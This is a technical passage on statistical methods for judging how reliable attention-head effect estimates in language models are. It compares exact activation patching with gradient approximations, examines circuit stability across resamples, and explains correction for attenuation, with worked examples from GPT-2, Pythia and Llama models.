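$$g_{h,s} = a\,\theta_h + b_h + \varepsilon_{h,s}.$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the true effect of head $h$, and $a$ (no longer an activation) is the factor by which the method shrinks or stretches the effects. The error $b_h$ is the same in every replicate for head $h$, while $\varepsilon_{h,s}$ is noise that averages to zero over replicates. If $a$ is the slope of the best-fitting line relating the heads' long-run scores to their true effects, then $b_h$ is uncorrelated with $\theta_h$ across heads. The variances of $\theta_h$, $b_h$ and $\varepsilon_{h,s}$ are $\tau^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

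Two approximate runs on separate prompts have both $a\theta_h$ and $b_h$ in common, so their reliability is

$$\rho_g = \frac{a^2\tau^2 + \sigma_b^2}{a^2\tau^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Only the first of these shared terms reflects the true effect. The squared correlation between the scores and the true effects is therefore

$$r^2_{g\theta} = \frac{a^2\tau^2}{a^2\tau^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

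For exact patching, $a$ is 1 and there is no fixed error, so the two quantities are equal. This is the standard result in classical test theory that the correlation between a score and the true score is the square root of the reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to people's ratings of images. The equality does not hold when there are fixed errors.

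The table compares exact patching with two hypothetical approximations, all with a signal variance of 1.

| Method | $a$ | Fixed-error variance | Noise variance | Reliability | Squared correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Approximation with fixed errors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Approximation with a weaker signal | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

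A researcher who looked only at reliability would prefer the approximation with fixed errors to exact patching, although it is much less accurate. With the weaker signal, reliability falls as far as accuracy does, so the drop correctly indicates the loss of accuracy. Shrinking the signal lowers reliability only because the noise doesn't shrink too. If the method had also multiplied the noise by 0.7, the noise variance would be 0.049 and the reliability would still be 0.91.

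The distinction also determines whether more data will help. In GPT-2 small, the compute for exact patching on one prompt pair is enough for gradient estimates on about 36 pairs. With 36 times as much data, the weaker-signal approximation would have a noise variance of 0.008. Its reliability and its squared correlation with the true effects would both rise to 0.98, better than exact patching for the same compute. The approximation with fixed errors would reach a reliability above 0.99, but its squared correlation would stop at 0.67.

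The recurring errors that Zhang and colleagues measured are the best evidence that fixed errors are substantial in real models. Their data also suggest that part of the error doesn't affect comparisons between heads. After they averaged over prompts, most heads' errors had the same sign, and the size of the mean error was 81% to 96% of the mean absolute error. An identical error in every head would leave $\sigma_b^2$ at zero and the ranking unchanged. But errors with the same sign can still differ greatly in size, as they did in GPT-2.

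### Variation between inputs

Méloux and colleagues compared how much each edge's exact score and its gradient score from edge attribution patching vary across inputs in GPT-2 small. For each type of score, they divided the edge's standard deviation across inputs by the absolute value of its mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often close to 0.5 for exact scores and often above 1 for gradient scores.

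The paper is inconsistent about which task these figures describe. Méloux and colleagues write that they restricted the experiment to the indirect-object task, but they label the main plot as Greater-Than. An appendix plot with the same pattern is labeled indirect-object, and they mention both tasks in their list of limitations. Most likely, they ran both and found similar results.

They conclude that gradient methods add noise to the natural variation between inputs, but they also report that the gradient scores generally had lower means and standard deviations than the exact scores. The ratio rose because the means fell proportionally more. For example, an edge with an exact mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might have a gradient mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.33, which raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1.1. That looks more like lost signal than added noise, and it resembles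 the approximation in the table with $a$ below 1. Exact patching can also produce ratios above 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found them for 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit.

The coefficient of variation divides a component's noise by its own mean. Reliability across heads or edges depends instead on how large the noise is relative to the differences between components, so neither ratio measures it. If every head had a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, each ratio would be 0.5, but the reliability would be zero because their means would not differ.

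An extra assumption makes it possible to convert one into the other. Suppose every head has the same coefficient of variation $c$, and let $\bar\theta$ be the average effect across heads. The reliability of an average over $n$ independent inputs is then

$$\rho_n = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + c^2(\tau^2 + \bar\theta^2)/n}.$$

The same ratio $c$ can give very different reliabilities, depending on the average effect $\bar\theta$. If positive and negative effects balance, so that $\bar\theta$ is zero, a single input gives a reliability of 0.80 when $c$ is 0.5 and 0.50 when $c$ is 1. If $\bar\theta$ is instead three times the spread between heads, the reliabilities are 0.29 and 0.09.

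Averaging over 100 independent inputs makes the standard error a tenth of the standard deviation, so a ratio of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05 and a ratio of 1 to 0.1. In the less favourable of the two examples, the reliabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.91. The gradient signal is often weaker than the noise on a single input, as Méloux and colleagues say, but circuit-finding methods usually average over many inputs.

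### How stable scores can give unstable circuits

Méloux and colleagues then tested whether the selected circuits change with the data. For each task, they used the gradient-averaging method EAP-IG to find a circuit with each of 100 bootstrap datasets. The average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.561.

That average combines very different results. The table gives the overlap for each model and task, along with the circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit's output differs from the full model's. The last column gives the overlap across newly generated datasets instead of resamples of one dataset.

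| Model | Task | Overlap, bootstrap | Circuit error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
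| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Indirect object | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement means little, because nearly every setting that Méloux and colleagues tried for that task selected a single edge. Without that score, the average overlap is 0.50. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8, and the one-edge circuit is the only one in the table above that threshold. In the Llama models, the predictions of the indirect-object and agreement circuits differed from the full model's on 66% to 80% of inputs. The instability of these circuits is therefore weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

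New datasets gave more similar circuits than resampling did, which is also odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges are sensitive to sampling noise while the general mechanism is robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets contain sampling noise too. It makes two bootstrap resamples of one dataset differ about as much as two independent datasets of the same size, so it can't explain the gap alone. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

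As with lists of significant heads, a low overlap doesn't imply the underlying scores are unreliable. Suppose head scores follow a normal distribution and a researcher keeps the top 14 of 144. If the scores from two runs correlate at 0.95, the expected Jaccard overlap is about 0.64. An overlap of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92, and an overlap of 0.8 requires nearly 0.99.

The overlap also depends on the size of the circuit. In the earlier example, 10 heads had large effects, 134 had none, and the estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.87. Keeping the top 10 heads would give the same set almost every time. Keeping the top 20 would add 10 inactive heads at random, and the overlap would drop to about 0.37 even though the scores had not changed.

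Edge scores in GPT-2 small seem to follow a similar pattern, with a stable core and unstable borderline edges. Méloux and colleagues varied the data, the estimator and several other settings at once on the Greater-Than task and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

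Some disagreement between circuits comes from the gradient method rather than from sampling. Méloux and colleagues ran different gradient methods on the same data for the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A method that averages only the gradients at the two endpoints selected nine edges, and a version of EAP-IG selected six. Only one edge appeared in both sets. Such differences reflect the fixed errors of the two methods, so more prompts would not remove them.

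Redundancy in the model is another possible cause. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that can perform the indirect-object task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined total, yet both always preferred the correct name. Two circuits can therefore differ almost completely without either being a measurement error. Redundancy is less likely to explain the bootstrap results, because EAP-IG ranks edges by average score and does not search for alternatives, so its circuit changes only when the scores do.

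### A more stable scoring method

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues responded with conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which they designed to make circuits more stable. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and computes a gradient at each step. Let $z_k$ be the activation on an edge after $k$ steps and $G_k$ the gradient of the metric there. The two scores are

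$$S_{\text{EAP-IG}} = (z_K - z_0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}G_k, \qquad S_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}G_k\cdot(z_{k+1}-z_k).$$

EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step the same weight, whereas CEAP weights it by how much the activation changes during that step. This difference matters when the activation changes more in some steps than in others.

In the counterexample from their proof, EAP-IG gives the higher score to the activation with the smaller effect. The first activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the metric responds with a slope of 1 in the first and last steps and 0 in the middle one. The true effect is 2/3. CEAP gives 2/3, while EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gives 1.11. The second activation rises by 1 in each of the three steps, with a constant slope of 1/3, so its true effect is 1, and both methods give 1. Wu and colleagues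 prove that CEAP always ranks activations correctly if the metric is a sum of separate contributions, one from each branch of the network.

The CEAP paper tested CEAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task, it drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit from each set, and measured the overlap between circuits in each of the six possible pairs. It did this separately for each sentence template and for a range of circuit sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The paper reports these results as plots and gives no average improvement to compare with the 0.561 from Méloux and colleagues.

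More stable circuits are not necessarily more accurate. In the three-part model, a new method could raise the overlap by reducing the noise or by introducing larger fixed errors. Wu and colleagues recognise an extreme version of this problem, in which a method selects the same circuit for every task. They rule it out by checking that CEAP's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as those of EAP-IG. But CEAP had no consistent advantage on that test, and they did not compare CEAP's scores with exact patching, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

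The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because later layers combine the heads' outputs nonlinearly, even though heads add those outputs to the residual stream. Like EAP-IG, CEAP also changes all components together, so its scores are not estimates of single-head effects. For whole heads, it also takes more compute than exact patching. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps, which takes roughly as much compute as 600 forward passes per prompt pair, while patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small exactly takes about 146 passes. CEAP saves compute only with far more components, such as the model's 32,491 edges.

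### A design for comparing the two methods

An experimenter can estimate every part of the three-part model by running exact and approximate scoring on the same heads over two separate sets of prompts.

1. Split the prompts into halves A and B, keeping each template and each name-swapped pair within one half.
2. Measure every head exactly on each half, which gives $x_A$ and $x_B$.
3. Compute gradient scores on each half, which gives $g_A$ and $g_B$. The metric, donors and direction of the patch must match those of the exact runs, and the scores must keep their signs.
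4. Correlate across heads within each method ($x_A$ with $x_B$, and $g_A$ with $g_B$).
5. Correlate between methods across opposite halves ($x_A$ with $g_B$, and $x_B$ with $g_A$), and average the two results.

Noise lowers the between-method correlation even if the approximation has no fixed error. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text affects language models' answers, gives the standard formula for two independently noisy measurements: the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing by that factor gives the correlation that unlimited data would produce,

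$$\frac{r_{xg}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{gg}}} = \frac{a\tau}{\sqrt{a^2\tau^2+\sigma_b^2}},$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{gg}$ are the within-method correlations and $r_{xg}$ is the between-method one. For positive $a$, the result is 1 if there is no fixed error and less than 1 otherwise.

The two hypothetical approximations show why all three correlations are necessary. Taking their variances to describe one half of the data, the design would give these values:

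| Approximation | Exact with exact | Approximate with approximate | Exact with approximate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed errors | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Weaker signal | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Both approximations have the same correlation with exact patching. But the first needs corrections from exact measurements, while the second only needs more prompts.

Using covariances instead of correlations also gives the scale factor $a$. The covariance of $x_A$ and $x_B$ estimates $\tau^2$, and dividing the covariance of $x_A$ and $g_B$ by this estimate gives $a$. Subtracting $a^2\tau^2$ from the covariance of $g_A$ and $g_B$ leaves $\sigma_b^2$.

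The between-method comparison has to use opposite halves because exact and approximate scores from the same prompts share much of their sampling noise. In the weaker-signal case, if the noise in the two methods correlated at 0.8, comparing them on the same half would give a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.75. The corrected value would then be 1.20, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. A same-prompt comparison can still measure how closely the approximation reproduces the exact result for those particular prompts.

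If exact patching of every head takes too much compute, a random sample of heads is enough, provided both halves use the same heads. The sample should not consist of the heads with the largest gradient scores. In experiments on neurons, Zhang and colleagues exactly measured the components with the largest estimates and shifted all the other estimates by the median error. This increased the error in eight of nine settings. A sample spread evenly across small and large estimates worked much better.

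The formulas apply to Pearson correlations, which a few heads with large effects can dominate, so repeating the calculation without those heads is worthwhile.

### The missing pair of reliabilities

A search in December 2026 found no study that reports the reliability of both exact and approximate effects for the same heads. Basavaraj and Kumar give split-half values for an exact intervention but did not run a gradient version. Pinier and colleagues compared exact and approximate effects on the same trials, so their correlations do not show how well either set would repeat on new trials. The rank correlations that Zhang and Wang report also compare the methods with each other and don't measure how repeatable either one is.

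The comparison of layer effects in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* has the same gap. The study attributes the near-zero correlation in the robot-control model π0.5 to a failure of the linear approximation. If both methods used the same inputs, prompt sampling cannot explain the result. But the correlation doesn't show whether the approximation's errors are the same on every input or vary in a way that would average out.

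Two teams already have data that could supply the missing values. Méloux and colleagues computed exact and gradient scores for the same edges on each input. They could estimate the reliability of both scores from each edge's mean and standard deviation, using the standard-error method, though only for edges, not whole heads. Zhang and colleagues have exact effects and gradient estimates for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and all 784 of Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 held-out groups of prompts per task. Splitting those groups in half would give the first reliabilities of both methods for whole heads, and an estimate of the fixed errors, without any new patching runs.

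## Correlating head effects with other properties of heads

The formula that corrects the agreement between exact and approximate scores for noise also applies to correlations between head effects and other properties of the heads, such as how strongly a head attends to a name, the size of its weight matrices, or how closely its outputs resemble human brain activity. Researchers compute these correlations to find out whether an easily computed statistic identifies the heads that matter. A weak correlation can mean that the two properties are only weakly related, or that at least one of the measurements is mostly noise.

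### How noise shrinks a correlation

Write the estimated effect of head $h$ as $x_h = \theta_h + e_h$ and the measured property as $y_h = \phi_h + u_h$, where $\theta_h$ and $\phi_h$ are the true values and $e_h$ and $u_h$ are noise. If the noise terms are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance, so $x$ and $y$ have the same covariance as $\theta$ and $\phi$. But noise does raise the variances. By the definition of reliability, the variance of $x$ is the variance of $\theta$ divided by $\rho_X$, and likewise for $y$. The observed correlation is therefore

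$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\theta,\phi)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(\theta)/\rho_X}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(\phi)/\rho_Y}} = r^{*}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y},$$

where $r^{*}$ is the correlation between the true values. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Dividing $r_{\text{obs}}$ by the square root gives the classical correction, which Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, traces to a 1904 paper by Charles Spearman.

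The formula also gives a noise ceiling, the highest correlation to expect from even a perfect predictor. A statistic computed from a head's weights has no sampling noise, so its reliability $\rho_Y$ is 1. If the head effects have a reliability of 0.80, the expected correlation with such a statistic is at most $\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.89, and the statistic can explain at most 80% of the variance in the estimated effects. If the property is instead an average over prompts with a reliability of 0.90, the ceiling falls to $\sqrt{0.72}$, or 0.85.

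Maier and colleagues point out that researchers often mistake the reliability itself for the highest possible correlation. In this example, that mistake would make a statistic that correlated at 0.80 with the effects look perfect. It would explain 64% of the variance out of a possible 80%, leaving a fifth of the explainable variance unexplained.

### The Pythia-160M correlation

Basavaraj and Kumar used this correction to test whether the cosine between a head's output and its own value vector predicts the effect of removing the output's component along that vector. In Pythia-160M, the rank correlation across heads was 0.149. The split-half reliabilities were 0.419 for the effect and 0.994 for the cosine, so the corrected correlation was $0.149 / \sqrt{0.419 \times 0.994} = 0.231$.

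The 0.149 correlation uses effects and cosines averaged over all 128 documents, but the reliabilities are for averages over 64. Averaging over both halves has already removed some of the noise that the divisor corrects for. Adjusting the reliabilities to 128 documents with the Spearman–Brown formula raises them to 0.591 and 0.997, which gives a divisor of 0.767 and a corrected correlation of 0.19. Basavaraj and Kumar acknowledge the mismatch and call their adjusted value a diagnostic, not an estimate of the true correlation.

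The next table repeats the calculation for all five models. It includes a second property, the excess, which is the cosine minus the head output's cosine with the value vector from a random earlier position. "Half" and "full" refer to the reliabilities in the divisor.

| Model | Cosine, raw | Half | Full | Excess, raw | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.49 | 0.279 | 0.313 | 0.30 |
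| Pythia-160M | 0.149 | 0.231 | 0.19 | 0.189 | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.025 | −0.034 | −0.03 | 0.249 | 0.342 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.187 | 0.232 | 0.21 | 0.249 | 0.307 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.00 | −0.124 | −0.158 | −0.14 |

The mismatch matters most where reliability is lowest, as in Pythia-160M. It doesn't change the overall result that the excess has a modest positive correlation with the effect in four models and a negative correlation in the largest model.

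All of these are rank correlations, for which nobody derived the formula. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction to rank correlations between two scores for language-model tasks, and describes it as exact for Pearson correlations but approximate for ranks. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018) explain why in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*. Noise changes the order of two units only if their true values are close together, so how much the correlation shrinks depends on both the amount of noise and the number of near-ties. They found no simple condition that guarantees a Spearman correlation will shrink at all.

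The approximation is good when the data are well behaved. In one of their simulations, both true values were normally distributed and the noise had half the variance of the signal, so each measurement had a reliability of 0.67. The Spearman correlation shrank by about a third, as the Pearson formula predicts.

The Spearman–Brown step is the weak point when this correction is applied to head effects. In the hypothetical model with 10 active heads and 134 inactive ones, the split-half Spearman correlation is 0.19, and more data would not raise it. A noiseless property that ranks the 10 active heads at the top and orders the others arbitrarily would also have a Spearman correlation of 0.19 with the estimated effects. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.19}$ gives 0.44, which is the correct value if the inactive heads count as tied. The Spearman–Brown formula would wrongly raise the reliability to 0.32, and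 the corrected correlation would be only 0.34. For Pythia-160M, the best answer therefore probably lies between 0.19 and 0.23.

The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for an association. If the cosine were unrelated to the effects and the heads were independent, a rank correlation at least as far from zero as 0.149 would occur about 7% of the time. Dividing by 0.767 scales the estimate and the chance fluctuations equally, so the 7% doesn't change. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker cites a similar warning from a 1996 article by Muchinsky that corrected correlations are unsuitable for hypothesis tests and don't replace precise measurement.

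Other choices can affect the correlation more than correcting for noise does. Basavaraj and Kumar found a raw correlation of 0.487 for the excess in an earlier run on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.189 in the later one. Between the runs they changed the length of the texts and how they combined the two halves, among other things, and they cannot tell which change was responsible. Correcting the later value for noise changes it by only about 0.06.

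### Dividing by a reliability close to zero

The correction uses estimated reliabilities, which can be near zero by chance. Li and Ni prove that this gives the corrected correlation an infinite mean squared error, even if the researcher computes the observed correlation and the reliabilities from separate replicates. The result applies when both reliability estimates are positive, so that the square root exists.

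The square of the corrected correlation is $r_{\text{obs}}^2/(\hat\rho_X\hat\rho_Y)$, which is at least $r_{\text{obs}}^2/\hat\rho_X$ because $\hat\rho_Y$ is below 1. Suppose $\hat\rho_X$ is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a small range above zero, with probability density $c$. Estimates between 0.01 and 0.1 then contribute

$$\int_{0.01}^{0.1}\frac{c}{t}\,dt = c\ln 10$$

to the average of $1/\hat\rho_X$. Estimates between 0.001 and 0.01 are a tenth as common but ten times as damaging, so they contribute the same amount again, as does every further step towards zero. The sum has no limit. Separate replicates make the numerator independent of the denominator, but they don't keep the denominator away from zero. The proof needs no Gaussian assumption.

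This matters less when there are more heads or their reliability is higher. The probability of a reliability estimate near zero falls exponentially as heads are added. With 144 heads and Pythia-160M's true reliability of 0.59, the risk is negligible under the Gaussian model. With only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit and a true reliability of 0.3, about 18% of experiments with two halves would give an estimate of zero or less.

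Li and Ni's real example correlates two scores for how hard a training image is to classify. One is based on the size of the prediction error early in training, and the other on how much the prediction fluctuates. They calculated the correlation separately for each of 100 image classes, with about 500 images per class and two training runs. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest value was 24,000. Near-zero reliabilities explain the most extreme values, but probably not all 70, because both scores came from the same training runs and shared some of their noise.

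Capping corrected correlations at 1 removes impossible values but doesn't make the correction accurate. In simulations with 50 units, a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for both measurements, the capped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for no correction.

### A gated correction

Li and Ni's alternative corrects a correlation only if the data show that both reliabilities are above zero. With $K$ samples of prompts, it applies to heads as follows.

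1. Compute the observed correlation, if possible on prompts that play no part in estimating the reliabilities.
2. For each measurement, use an F-test on the ratio of MSB to MSW to check whether the heads differ by more than noise alone would produce, at the 10% level. If either measurement fails, report the uncorrected correlation and state that the correction was declined.
3. Replace each estimated reliability with an upper confidence bound, $u = 1-(1-\hat\rho_K)/q$. Here $q$ is the value that an F distribution with $N(K-1)$ and $N-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds 10% of the time.
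4. Check whether the noise changes with the score, by correlating the ranks of each head's variance across samples and its mean. If the result is beyond ±0.5, compute a second bound from 400 bootstrap resamples of the heads and use the larger one.
5. If the observed correlation uses a different number of samples from the reliabilities, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. Divide the observed correlation by $\sqrt{u_X u_Y}$ and cut off the result at ±1.

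With 144 heads and two halves, $q$ is about 1.24, and a measurement passes the test if its estimated reliability is above roughly 0.19. An estimated reliability of 0.80 gives an upper bound of 0.84. With that bound, an observed correlation of 0.40 with a noiseless weight statistic would rise to 0.44, compared with 0.45 under the ordinary correction. The Pythia-160M correlation would become about 0.18. Using upper bounds always makes the correction smaller, and here no accepted correction could multiply the correlation by more than about 2.9.

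The benefit depends heavily on the number of units. The table gives mean squared errors from Li and Ni's simulations, in which the true correlation was 0.4 and the reliabilities were 0.2.

| Units | No correction | Ordinary correction, cut off at ±1 | Gated correction | Runs in which the gate declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

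With 500 units, the gated method more than halves the error. With 100 or fewer, it mostly avoids increasing the error by leaving the correlation uncorrected. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which is close to the sizes where the method helps little, although it would correct more often if reliability were higher. The method is also too cautious when the true correlation is strong. At a true correlation of 0.8 with 50 units, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for another method that sets a minimum reliability by simulation.

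The corrected correlation always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. The statistical guarantee assumes that the true values and the noise are both Gaussian and that the noise has equal variance for every unit. Under these assumptions, there is at least an 80% chance that the corrected correlation is no larger in magnitude than a correction with the true reliabilities would give. This is not a confidence interval for $r^{*}$. Li and Ni also tried an interval, but at a reliability of 0.2 its average width was about 1.9, out of a possible 2.

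Head effects fit the Gaussian model poorly. Li and Ni found that heavy-tailed noise hardly changed the method's accuracy, but they drew the true values from a normal distribution in every simulation, so they did not test a few large effects among many near zero. The check in step 4 can also miss a relationship between variance and effect size. If heads with large positive and large negative effects are both noisy, the variance rises at both ends of the scale and its rank correlation with the mean can be close to zero.

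### Noise that both measurements share

Everything so far assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, but they may be related if both measurements come from the same prompts. Suppose a researcher correlates the effect of patching each head with how strongly the head attends to the correct name. When a head happens to attend to that name more than usual on a prompt, patching it probably also has a larger effect than usual. A sample with many such prompts gives this head too high a value on both measures.

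If the errors correlate at $c$ across heads, the observed correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r^{*}\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y} + c\sqrt{(1-\rho_X)(1-\rho_Y)}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.6, no true correlation and $c = 0.5$, the observed correlation is 0.20. The usual correction divides this by 0.6, which gives 0.33 and makes a spurious association look stronger. In Li and Ni's simulations with two replicates, a single-replicate reliability of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.7, errors that correlated at 0.3 also inflated the corrected estimate, by 0.15. The excess halved each time the number of replicates doubled.

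Measuring the effects on one half of the prompts and the property on the other half removes the extra term, as in the comparison of exact and gradient scores. Each measurement then uses half the data, so the half-sample reliabilities are the right ones to divide by.

Li and Ni did the equivalent for their image scores on all 50,000 training images. The errors of the two scores from one training run correlated at 0.28. When each score came from a different run, the scores correlated at 0.64, which their method corrected to 0.88. The corrected correlation was 0.94 when both scores came from the same runs. This difference is in the expected direction, but the true correlation is unknown.

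Shared noise matters little when one of the measurements has almost no noise. A statistic computed from the weights alone doesn't depend on prompts, so it can't share prompt noise with the head effects. In Pythia-160M, the cosine has a full-sample reliability of 0.997, so even perfectly correlated errors could contribute only about 0.035 to the observed correlation of 0.149. The risk is greatest when both measurements are noisy, for example when correlating head effects on two tasks that use the same names and donors.

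### Bias in the noise ceiling

Maier and colleagues studied brain recordings, in which stimuli correspond to heads and repeated trials correspond to samples of prompts. If the signal is the same in every trial and there are enough stimuli, the standard-error method has no systematic error. The same is true of the split-half method if the trials are also equally noisy.

If the signal differs between trials, both methods underestimate the ceiling, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trials. In patching, this can happen when each replicate uses a different sentence template and the templates engage different heads. Suppose the heads' shared effects have a variance of 1, and each of two templates adds template-specific effects with a variance of 0.5 and noise with the same variance. Averaging over the two templates halves the template-specific and noise variances,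 so the total variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A property that perfectly tracked the heads' average effects on these two templates could reach a correlation of $\sqrt{1.25/1.5}$, or 0.91, with the measured averages, but the estimated ceiling is $\sqrt{1/1.5}$, or 0.82.

The estimate of 0.82 is too low for a claim about these two templates but right for a claim about templates in general, where template-specific effects count as noise.

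When the signal is weak, setting negative estimates to zero biases the ceiling upwards instead. This bias disappears with enough stimuli, but two of Maier and colleagues' three datasets had only 100 and 200 stimuli, which is similar to the number of heads in a small language model. Noise shared across trials also raises the ceiling. An error in the ceiling biases the corrected correlation in the opposite direction, so a ceiling that is too high makes the correlation too small.

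When the estimated ceiling is only a lower bound on the true ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the observed correlation to the corrected one, capped at 1. In the template example, an observed correlation of 0.40 would give a range of 0.40 to 0.49. The range reflects uncertainty about the ceiling but not the correlation's sampling error.

### Correlations near zero

Correcting for unreliability leaves an observed correlation of zero at zero, but lower reliability widens the range of true correlations consistent with it. Suppose a property measured without noise has an observed correlation of exactly zero with the estimated effects of 144 heads. The approximate 95% range for the true correlation is −0.17 to 0.17 if the effect estimates have a reliability of 0.9, −0.37 to 0.37 if it is 0.2, and −0.73 to 0.73 if it is 0.05. These ranges treat the heads as independent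 and the reliability as known, so the real uncertainty is greater.

In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine and the removal effect had a rank correlation of 0.003 across 1,024 heads, even though the effect's full-sample reliability was good, at about 0.77. The same calculation gives a range of about −0.07 to 0.08 for the true rank correlation. The cosine is therefore almost useless for ranking that model's heads by this effect, although the two could still have a U-shaped relationship.

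A low correlation between two versions of an experiment can also expose a mistake. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared correct zero ablation with a faulty version that zeroes part of the attention layer's mixed output. The two sets of head effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. If the correct effects were as repeatable here as in the paper's test on two sets of prompts, noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.057 only if the faulty version had a reliability of about 0.01. The faulty version is much more likely to be measuring something else.

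Pinier and colleagues' comparison of heads with human brain activity is harder to interpret. They gave each head a brain score, which measures how well the similarities between its outputs for eight abstract patterns match the similarities between people's brain responses to the same patterns. The rank correlation between brain scores and patching effects was 0.03 in Llama-3.1-70B. Across 17 models, it averaged 0.017 and ranged from −0.017 to 0.077. They do not report the reliability of either measure.

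Both measures are probably noisy. The eight patterns provide only 28 pairs to compare, and most heads in the ranking by effect have tiny effects. For every model except the 70B, the effects were also gradient estimates, and in the 70B model the ranks of such estimates correlated at only 0.60 with those of the exact effects. Still, noise alone would have to be extreme to hide a substantial association. For a true correlation of 0.3 to appear as 0.017, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.06.

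Pinier and colleagues also removed heads in order of brain score and measured the loss of accuracy, a test that doesn't depend on the full ranking by effect. Over the first 30% of heads removed, accuracy fell more than under random removal in 15 of the 17 models. The average extra loss peaked at 12.8 percentage points, compared with 42.6 points when heads were ranked by patching effect. Heads with high brain scores therefore contribute to the task despite the near-zero correlation, unless they are in layers where removing any head greatly reduces accuracy. Random controls matched by layer would separate these explanations, but Pinier and colleagues did not use them.

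## From a reliable set of effects to claims about particular heads

A reliability figure describes all of a model's heads together. Researchers usually want to make narrower claims, for example that head 9.9 matters more than head 9.6, or that five particular heads are responsible for a behaviour. A high figure supports only some of these claims.

### One figure for very different sets of heads

Suppose that 4 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have a true effect of 1 logit, the other 140 have no effect, and the estimates contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The true effects have a variance of (4/144) × (140/144), or 0.027, and the noise has a variance of 0.01, so the reliability is 0.027/0.037, or 0.73. All of that reliability comes from the difference between the active and inactive heads. Within either group, the reliability is zero because every head has the same true effect.

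If the 144 true effects instead followed a normal distribution with the same variance, the reliability would still be 0.73, but the data would support different claims.

| | Four active heads | Normally distributed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pairs of heads in the same order in two runs | 53% | 76% |
| Heads in the top four of both runs | 4 | 1.4 on average |

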